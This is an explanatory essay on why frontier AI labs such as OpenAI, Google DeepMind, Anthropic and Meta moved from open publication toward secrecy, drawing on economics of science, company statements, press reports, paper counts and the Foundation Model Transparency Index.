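# Why frontier AI labs stopped publishing openly, and how secrecy changes when governments take an interest

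## What open publication is, and the four reasons for withholding research

Open publication means releasing a research result with enough detail for an outsider to check it and build on it. University scientists have long worked this way. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They once published most of their methods too, but now keep most of them private.

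There are three competing explanations for the change: papers help rivals, they help people who want to do harm, and governments have begun to take an interest in what the labs know. These explanations overlap, and a company can cite one while acting on another. Nuclear physicists had a similar argument in 1939 and 1940, as did cryptographers some decades later.

### How science rewards disclosure

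In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a norm of common ownership gives scientists a reason to share their discoveries. Under this norm, findings belong to the scientific community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Recognition depends on publication, so the wish for credit and the duty to share both encourage scientists to publish. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm" and pointed to Henry Cavendish, the British physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had nothing to gain from silence, but the novelist Aldous Huxley thought such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton inferred the norm from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, which is good evidence of what they think they owe each other but weaker evidence of how they behave.

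The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David asked what incentives sustain such a norm. In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), they argued that science and technology are two reward systems that may deal with exactly the same subject. In science, whoever discloses a finding first gains reputation, while in technology, whoever can stop others from using the knowledge, by patent or by secrecy, gains profit.

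In a later primer, *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003), David explained why the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the reward. Attendance at the laboratory is a poor measure of research, so a university pays a fixed salary and adds rewards for results, such as promotion, prizes and standing among colleagues. A second paper that repeats the first adds only some reassurance that the finding holds, so the reward goes to whoever found it first. Researchers establish that they were first by publishing, which also lets others test the claim sooner and waste less effort on finding the same thing again.

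Secret government research fits this two-way scheme badly. In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) class military laboratories as technology because their findings stay secret, even though taxpayers fund them. David treats defence research as a separate sphere. David's version is more useful for the history of secrecy, since weapons laboratories keep secrets for reasons other than profit.

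### Why machine learning published so freely

Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, followed the scientific reward system but moved unusually fast. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known researchers, counted a deadline roughly every two months. Researchers also post preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, on the free server arXiv, which Bengio credits with greatly speeding up the circulation of results. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho recounts that Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Facebook, argued for a new publishing model because computer scientists were complaining that highly selective conferences and blind reviewing slowed progress.

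Many researchers also shared their code. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) drew on Papers with Code, a website that matched papers to their code and held about 130,000 entries. Academics and company researchers both produce papers and code, but according to Houssard, academics write code to get papers published, while company researchers gain standing from the code itself, which can also earn their employers money.

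Companies also published openly on a large scale. Baruffaldi and Poege (2024) note in *Like stars* that Google sponsored the 2017 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's leading meetings, and had its name on 75 papers there, more than any other institution. In *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*, Hertzmann (2023) gives an insider's reasons for companies to publish. Good researchers want to publish, so a company that lets them can hire and keep them. Referees provide expert criticism for free. Papers can also help employees learn about work done elsewhere in their own company. As Hertzmann heard the story, Microsoft engineers could not get the Kinect, a gaming device that works without a controller, to recognise body positions reliably. They searched the literature and found that some of the best papers came from Microsoft Research.

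The economists Miserocchi, Noray and Wu have since measured the hiring effect in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026). They used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that posts every submission online, including rejected papers, with its referee reports. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar reviews but were not. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by 2 to 6 percentage points within one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Firms could use the conference to find recruits only because the candidates' work was public.

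Five years after the move, these researchers' output of AI papers had fallen by about 46 percent relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track university posts. The true fall may be smaller, since people who hope for a company job may write more than usual beforehand. A decline still fits Dasgupta and David's theory, which predicts that people who change reward systems disclose less, even when they stay in the same field. It also suggests that the companies' openness was fragile, because a firm that publishes in order to recruit can stop once the people it wants will come anyway.

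### What a lab can release and what it can keep

A finished model comes with many separate things, and its maker can release or keep each of them. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists 17 components and sorts them into three classes of completeness. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the scheme in a 2025 guide for policymakers, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). A shorter list is enough to follow what labs withhold:

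- the idea, which may be no more than the knowledge that some approach works;
- the method, meaning how the company made the model: its architecture (the design of the network), data, training procedure and computing power;
- the code, which includes programs for training the model and separate programs for running it;
- the weights, the numbers a trained model consists of (whoever has them can run the model);
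- the data itself, as opposed to a description of it;
- the test results;
- the outputs, meaning whatever the model produces when someone uses it.

Ideas are the hardest of these to keep secret because, as David points out, knowing that something can be done is already a step towards finding out how. Outputs are the easiest to sell without giving away the rest, because a company can let customers send requests to a model over the internet and return only the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses Anthropic's Claude 4 as its example of this arrangement.

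Outsiders need different materials to build on a model than to check it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that those who want to adapt a model to a new use need the weights above all. Once they have the weights, a licence that forbids harmful uses is hard to enforce. Those who want to reproduce the model from scratch need the training code and the data. A technical report, the company's own document about a model, may help with neither. *The Model Openness Framework* asks that such a report explain how the model performs and the implications of using it, but accepts that it may lack the detail needed to replicate the results.

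DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, shows that a release can be more open in some respects than in others. Anyone can download the weights. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the size of the larger version (1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time) and sets out the architecture in equations, down to the 20 rounds of a normalising step that keeps training stable. It also includes test results, among them reasoning tests on which, by DeepSeek's own estimate, the model trails the best closed ones by three to six months. But although DeepSeek trained the larger version on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the report spends less than one of its more than fifty pages on how the company assembled that data.

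So an outsider can run DeepSeek-V4, study its design and in principle alter it, but has little means of checking what went into it. Altering a model this large takes a lot of computing power, and *When Openness Fails* (2025) makes the general point that permission to modify a model is of little use to people who cannot afford the computing. The Allen Institute's OLMo, by contrast, comes with its training data and the whole training pipeline, so *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes it as fully open.

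Several writers have tried to place degrees of openness on one scale. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises a version by the policy researcher Irene Solaiman, which has six steps from fully open to fully closed. A scale is useful for comparing whole releases, but it can obscure who benefits from them. Weights released without an explanation mostly help people who want to use or adapt a model, while a full explanation without weights mostly helps a rival with enough computing power to repeat the work. A company worried about competitors should therefore hold back different things from a company worried about misuse, which gives outsiders one way to test a company's stated reason.

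### Four reasons for withholding

Priority secrecy means keeping a result quiet until publication so that no one else gets the credit first. The scientific reward system produces it because, as Barba Navaretti and colleagues observe, a researcher who reveals half a result may lose the more important half to a rival. The historian Spencer Weart gives an example in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In January 1939 a telegram reached Columbia University in New York with the news that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who saw it, took this (perhaps wrongly) for the usual caution of a scientist who was not ready to publish. Weart contrasts that caution with what Szilard wanted, an agreement among physicists to keep dangerous results on nuclear chain reactions away from the dictatorships. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still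 have sent their papers to journals, but only to certify who came first, so they could have received credit without the disclosure that normally comes with it.

Commercial secrecy means keeping a result private because rivals would profit from it. Hertzmann remembers a company lawyer who objected to researchers inventing something and immediately wanting to tell every competitor. The law permits this secrecy, and Merton quotes an 1897 American court decision under which someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". Even developers who call their AI releases open sometimes leave components out for this reason, and *Beyond the Binary* counts competitive advantage among the legitimate reasons for doing so.

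Misuse withholding means keeping a result private because someone could do harm with it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail and noted that neither affected any system in production. Anthropic thus published one set of findings in detail and withheld the details of a similar set, and the obvious difference between them was the harm that publication could do. The motive is seldom this clear, because a method withheld for fear of misuse also stays out of rivals' hands.

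Under state secrecy, a government requires research to be withheld and backs that requirement with law, contract or security clearance. In the 1930s, while living in England, Szilard patented some early ideas for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to declare the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. He was worried about misuse, as he was in his later appeal to fellow physicists, but in this case only the government could lift the secrecy.

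The same worry can lead to such different arrangements that cases also differ in who decides, what the secrecy covers, what enforces it, and when it ends. In priority secrecy, the researcher decides to keep unfinished work secret, self-interest enforces the secrecy, and it ends when the paper appears. An employer with a commercial secret has stronger tools, such as contracts and prepublication review, a check that a paper must pass before it goes out. Misuse withholding sometimes relies only on self-censorship, an agreement among researchers or editors without legal force. A state can punish people who reveal its secrets, which may last until an official chooses to release them.

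The cryptography findings of December 2026 are a mixed case. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods themselves, but in "close consultation" with the US government about what to disclose and when. They made public that the weaknesses exist, but not how they found them. To enforce the secrecy, they mention restricted access and tighter security around their most capable models, but no legal order. They set no date for publishing the methods. Their reason for withholding them should weaken as the internet moves to newer cryptographic standards, which do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

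## How publication policy changed at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Executives and researchers in the industry tend to date the end of open publication to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) quotes Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company You.com, as saying that before then "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". ChatGPT then showed how much money a company could make by selling a model. The date fits Google fairly well, but OpenAI and Meta less well. OpenAI's founders were discussing a retreat from openness within weeks of announcing the company, and Meta kept releasing the weights of its main models for years after ChatGPT came out.

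The evidence differs by company. OpenAI and Anthropic put in writing what they expected to withhold. Google has said little publicly about its rules for papers, so the best evidence is what its staff have written or told reporters. For Meta, the main evidence is the terms on which it released each model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit. In the founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, the founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". This was weaker than a promise to publish everything, but OpenAI's early practice was open. In an undated mission statement, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said it published at the top machine learning conferences and gave away software tools. Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, gave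 Congress a similar account in April 2018, listing among OpenAI's contributions "new algorithms and associated code" and tools that other researchers used.

OpenAI's founders had already privately discussed ending this openness. The discussion was prompted by an essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early funders, with a request for counter-arguments. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, sent Musk his view of the essay, in a thread collected by Internal Tech Emails, an online archive of technology companies' correspondence. Sutskever summarised its argument that if AI at some point improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that releases everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware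 to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the company's name as a promise to spread the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued the company, and chose quotations to show that he had agreed to less openness. The quotation in the main text of its post stops just before a parenthesis, which VentureBeat printed from the email. In it, Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". So he expected OpenAI to stop sharing everything because of the danger, but wanted it to stay open until then to help with hiring, a benefit that Miserocchi and colleagues later measured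 at the big technology firms. If that was the general view at OpenAI, its openness was meant to be temporary from the start.

OpenAI wrote in its public charter of April 2018 that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter does not mention competition as a reason to publish less. However, OpenAI later said that its leaders had realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and that they had decided late that year to create a for-profit company. They may already have foreseen that investors would want something in return for their money. The dates are consistent with this, but no document from the time confirms it.

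The forecast had only a limited effect for some years. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, but its 2020 paper on GPT-3, the successor, still gave the model's size and the make-up of its training data.

The larger break came with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. It runs to about a hundred pages, mostly on test results and risks. On the method, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer (the network design behind most current language models), trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and other architectural details, as well as the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it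 on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of disclosure.

The charter's forecast had not mentioned competition, and the report did not rank the two reasons. The list of omissions alone cannot show which weighed more. A model's size and training budget are of little use to a fraudster but very useful to a company that can afford to train something similar. They would also be useful to a reckless builder with an overwhelming amount of hardware, like the person in Sutskever's 2016 email. A lab would therefore leave out the same facts whether it feared such a person or an ordinary competitor.

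OpenAI now publishes much of what it discloses about a new model in a system card, its own document about the model's tests and risks. Google and Meta call these documents model cards. Companies do not always publish them when they release the product. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for research tasks, weeks late. At that point, Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming".

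The charter also forecast more sharing of safety research, and OpenAI has followed through to some extent. It runs a blog on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The opening post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published", such as ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. The blog adds to the public record on how to control models, but it doesn't disclose more about how OpenAI builds its products.

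### Google DeepMind

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later used it in the models behind ChatGPT. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, reportedly told staff that they could share papers only after the work had gone into products. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing people with knowledge of the meeting. Between the meeting and the Post's report, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. According to the official announcement (Google DeepMind, 2023), the new unit would create "the next generation of AI breakthroughs and products" and needed to work "with greater speed" to do so.

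Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI systems fail, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at the company. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should avoid "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", and he blamed the change on leaders who did not share these beliefs. Outsiders might not have noticed the change because his papers kept coming out, but he said he could write them only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

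Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, and he was explaining a move to a competitor. But a month later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported similar complaints from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's edge. The rules included a six-month embargo on papers the company considered strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

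DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, drawing on the same report, lists papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini (Google's main family of models) or compared it unfavorably with competitors. DeepMind also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile". One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some scientists left directly because of it.

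These rules protect different things. An embargo on a strategic paper is commercial secrecy, since it gives Google six months to use a method before anyone else can. Holding back an unflattering comparison protects the product's reputation, because the comparison contains no method for a rival to copy. Staff said the reason for withholding a paper on a flaw in someone else's model was how it would look, though fear of misuse could in principle be a reason too. Some of the policy on competitors is thus closer to public relations, which is the part that bothered Carlini.

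DeepMind replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year and takes part in the major AI events, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. ITdaily reports that it also acknowledged a change in its policy, which went back to the 2023 merger. The reply and the complaints can both be true. A year earlier, in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), Daniel Zhang of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI had said that big technology companies still published many papers, but that those papers were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work.

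ServiceNow, a software company smaller than Google, has similar rules. Nicolas Chapados, its vice-president of research, told Hemmadi that his group was less likely to publish on technology it was building into products. When it does publish on such work, it sometimes files for intellectual property protection first, and it replaces its own datasets with public ones, so readers can learn and test the idea without seeing ServiceNow's data. Albergotti reported that the chief executive of a major AI company "looked at me like I was crazy" when asked whether the firm would publish its discoveries.

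In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the scientists who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting protein structures, had moved to other work within the past year. Almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice-president of research, as saying that for nine years the strategy had been to concentrate on grand challenges, each with a concrete goal. Kohli said the strategy "has evolved" and that DeepMind now also builds Gemini-powered systems to help scientists in general. Such a shift could reduce open publication without any new rule, because scientists who move from proteins to Gemini enter the area where publication review is strictest. But others moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics,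 where the company may have less to hide.

A dispute at Google DeepMind in November 2026 was more about speech than papers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among employees in London over legally binding limits on what they may say. Some contracts restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google said that it does not enforce this clause against former employees and that new recruits now sign different terms. Researchers want it to amend the older contracts too. Much of the evidence about DeepMind's publication rules comes from its staff. Those bound by such a clause have good reason to speak anonymously or keep quiet, and outsiders cannot tell how many did.

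### Anthropic

Jack Clark was one of the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021. Six years after he told Congress what OpenAI had shared, he was back in Washington. He warned Albergotti that unless governments paid for large-scale public computing, a narrow group would hold "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish", and Anthropic was by then part of that group.

Anthropic never had an open period comparable to OpenAI's. It said in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally does not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at all kinds of tasks, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. This reason resembles withholding research to prevent misuse, but the harm Anthropic had in mind was a faster race among developers, which can happen without anyone having bad intentions.

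Eleven months later the policy looked the same from outside, but the reported reason had changed. Albergotti reported that Anthropic said it was still committed to publishing all of its safety research, and that it was holding back its capabilities findings "for competitive purposes". That phrase is Albergotti's paraphrase, so it is limited evidence of the company's reasoning. Both reasons may well have been true. But by 2024 Anthropic was selling some of the most advanced models available, and every strong model pushes other companies to catch up, so Anthropic could not easily justify withholding research solely by a wish to slow progress.

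Carlini gave a third account shortly before he joined Anthropic from Google, after more than twenty hours of conversations with its people, from the founders to junior researchers. As he understood them, they think that training the best models and designing products is important work, "but that isn't research, and so it's not published". He also understood them to believe that safety research should be shared, because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

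This places Dasgupta and David's division between science and technology inside a single company. Safety researchers can work for recognition, as they would at a university, while their colleagues keep trade secrets. The division is weakest where safety and capabilities overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety result and also improves the product, and Anthropic decides how to classify it. The division also doesn't cover everything the company finds. For its 2026 cryptography results, the possible damage mattered more than whether they counted as safety or capabilities.

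### Meta

Meta stayed open the longest of the four labs. In February 2024 Albergotti called it "the lone outlier" because it made its research public and let almost anyone use its Llama models. He described Llama as only partially open-source, and its licence did require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Even so, successive versions became the basis for thousands of applications and research projects, according to The Next Web (2026).

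On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a group it had assembled at great expense to keep pace with its rivals. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described Spark as closed, with its design and code kept private, and called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. The Next Web reported that Meta hoped to release later versions under an open-source licence.

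Four months later, on 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI* makes clear that Glimmer is a separate model based on Spark, which was still closed, though the headline could suggest that Meta had opened its best model. According to Hugging Face (2026), which hosts the weights, Meta made Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Glimmer can run on a single graphics processor, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* notes, and has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the larger version of DeepSeek-V4. An open version of Muse Spark 1.2 was supposed to follow.

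The new licence is more generous than Llama's in one respect. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, noted that it has no commercial restrictions, but that Meta released only the weights, without the training data, code and other components. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) presents the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs", according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Meta therefore had a competitive reason to release Glimmer's weights, and plausibly had one to keep Spark closed.

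Meta released its next flagship models on 12 October. *Muse Wonder* (2026) announces that customers can use Muse Wonder through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and through Meta's coding product, Muse Code. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, is for Muse Code subscribers. The announcement names the data centre where Meta trained the models and links to a report on the evaluations. It attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to "larger, stronger base models", but does not give the size of those models in that explanation. The 2026 releases suggest that Meta divides its models by strength, selling access to the best and giving away the weights of a smaller one. Meta has not announced this as a rule, and a release of Spark's weights would weaken the pattern.

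### The record by date

| Date | Company | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Founders "strongly" encourage researchers to publish | Company statement |
| January 2016 | OpenAI | Sutskever writes that the company need not share the science | Internal email, released by OpenAI in 2024 |
| April 2018 | OpenAI | Charter forecasts less publishing, for safety and security | Company statement |
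| February 2023 | Google | Papers must wait until products use the work | People with knowledge of the meeting, via The Washington Post |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 report omits size, data, computing power and training method | Company statement |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Company generally does not publish capabilities research | Company statement |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Competition given as the reason for the same practice | Company position as paraphrased by Albergotti |
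| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on strategic papers | Seven current and former scientists, via the Financial Times |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark is closed | Press reports of the launch |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer's weights come out under Apache 2.0 | Release terms |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder is available through an API and Muse Code | Company statement |
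| By November 2026 | Google DeepMind | New hires get changed contract terms on criticism | Company reply, via Radar Digital |

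## What the counts of papers and disclosures show

Frontier labs still publish many papers, so they have not literally stopped publishing. Studies that count papers find that the companies' share of AI research fell, but the decline began before ChatGPT came out. The loss of openness is easier to see in what companies disclose about their main models, which paper counts barely reflect.

### Company papers at conferences

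*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from the main programmes of five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The study used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check each paper for authors who worked for a company and for seven kinds of information that help an outsider repeat an experiment, such as code, public datasets and hardware details.

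The share of experimental papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. Coakley and colleagues at one point describe this as a fall in the number of company papers, but the graph they cite shows a percentage. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies would have published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2021 only if their share had fallen by more than about 45 percent. A smaller share may just mean that universities increased their output faster.

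Relative to university papers, the company papers that still appear are better documented than they used to be. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on each kind of information, at each conference, in each year. University papers usually did better until 2017, and company papers have usually done better since. Over the whole period, company papers led in 200 comparisons and university papers in 177, with one tie, a difference small enough to be chance. In 2024 company papers more often explained how they had divided their data for training and testing, but university papers shared code more often at all five conferences. This is roughly what one would expect from cautious companies, because a rival can do more with working code than with a description of how the data was divided.

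Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research, written by people with academic backgrounds about work that no longer gives their employer a competitive advantage. If so, company papers look better documented partly because companies have stopped submitting the work they most want to protect. The researchers could not test this because their study covers only what companies chose to publish.

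Over the same decade, the field as a whole became more open. The share of papers with both code and public data rose from 11 to 64 percent. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers whose results an outsider could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent, although they base this on an earlier team's attempts to reproduce the results of just 22 papers. So a general loss of interest in sharing does not explain why the frontier labs stopped publishing openly.

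Some of the study's categories are crude. It counts a university paper with one co-author at a small firm as a company paper, just like one written entirely inside Google. It counts a link to code as shared code, even if the link is dead or the code is incomplete.

Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar turning point in funding rather than employment. They used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022 to identify which had corporate funding. The company-funded share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

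Citations to this work moved in the opposite direction. Gnewuch and colleagues compared each group's citations with the number expected if citations were proportional to the number of papers. By 2021, company-funded papers were getting more than their proportional share. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of the company-funded ones had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of those with public or non-profit funding and 2 percent of those with no funding.

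Gnewuch and colleagues infer that big companies no longer need conferences to get attention, because they can put technical reports on their own websites. One of their examples, the GPT-4 report, came out in 2023, after their data end, so it cannot explain the dip they measured. They also mention the pandemic and cost-cutting as possible causes.

Acknowledgements are an imperfect guide to who paid for research, because authors forget them and a company's own staff have little reason to thank their employer for a grant. The study also leaves out NeurIPS, where Google published heavily in 2017, because the database did not cover it. Although the title refers to Big Tech, the study's corporate group includes funders of any size that were neither public nor non-profit.

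In both studies, the peak came before ChatGPT appeared and before Google reportedly tightened its rules on papers, so those events may have deepened the decline but cannot have started it. Neither study singles out the frontier labs, so neither is good evidence for Socher's account that every major lab published freely until ChatGPT.

### What companies still publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers identified 1,178 of these as papers on safety and reliability. Institutions that shared a paper received credit in proportion to their number of authors.

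By that measure, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, produced 969 of the company papers. OpenAI produced 64 and Anthropic 62, so totals for "the labs" mostly reflect Google's output.

Safety and reliability made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. This fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated plans to keep sharing safety work while holding back more of their other research.

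The companies published much less about what happens when people use their products. Only about 4 percent of their papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. The companies produced 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while the universities produced 53 on each. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that could hurt sales or bring on regulation, and they point to lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If they are right, some of the gap has little to do with concern about rivals or misuse, and is closer to DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons of Gemini.

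However, the universities, which have no product to protect, devoted only 6 percent of their papers to these subjects. This may be partly because the companies hold the records of how people use the models, so outsiders have little to study. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) say attention to problems such as bias has declined partly because of commercial pressure and partly because of growing concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival).

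Yearly paper counts fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, as one would expect from the stricter vetting its scientists described to the Financial Times. But counts also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities had no such rules, so something else must be contributing to the fall, possibly the way the database picks up recent papers.

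The database, OpenAlex, contains no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, including research blog posts but not system cards. They did not search Meta's website, which may be why their count includes only 64 Meta papers.

### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure directly. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, as are nearly all the models in this history. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), set out to show whether developers become more or less transparent over time. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities give each company a point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. The items cover the resources used to build its flagship model (such as data,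 labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information that the researchers gathered |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports; the researchers gathered information on the other six |

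*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, concludes that the improvement of 2024 has been reversed. The averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and companies used them to disclose new information on an average of nearly 17 items. Readers did gain from this, but the gain came more from companies answering a questionnaire than from any change in how they published.

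According to the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers also rewrote the list of items for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy.

The list of companies also changed. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, all in their first year on the Index. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49 instead of 41. So roughly half of the 17-point fall comes from adding them, not from other companies disclosing less.

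The scores of individual companies are better evidence. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a Stanford HAI summary by members of the Index team. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The harder questions probably explain some of these drops, and could explain all of one as small as Anthropic's. But IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores on the same questions, and IBM's 95 is the highest in the Index's history. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and are now last and second-to-last.

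Some of the missing information is easy to identify. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that still scores well, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

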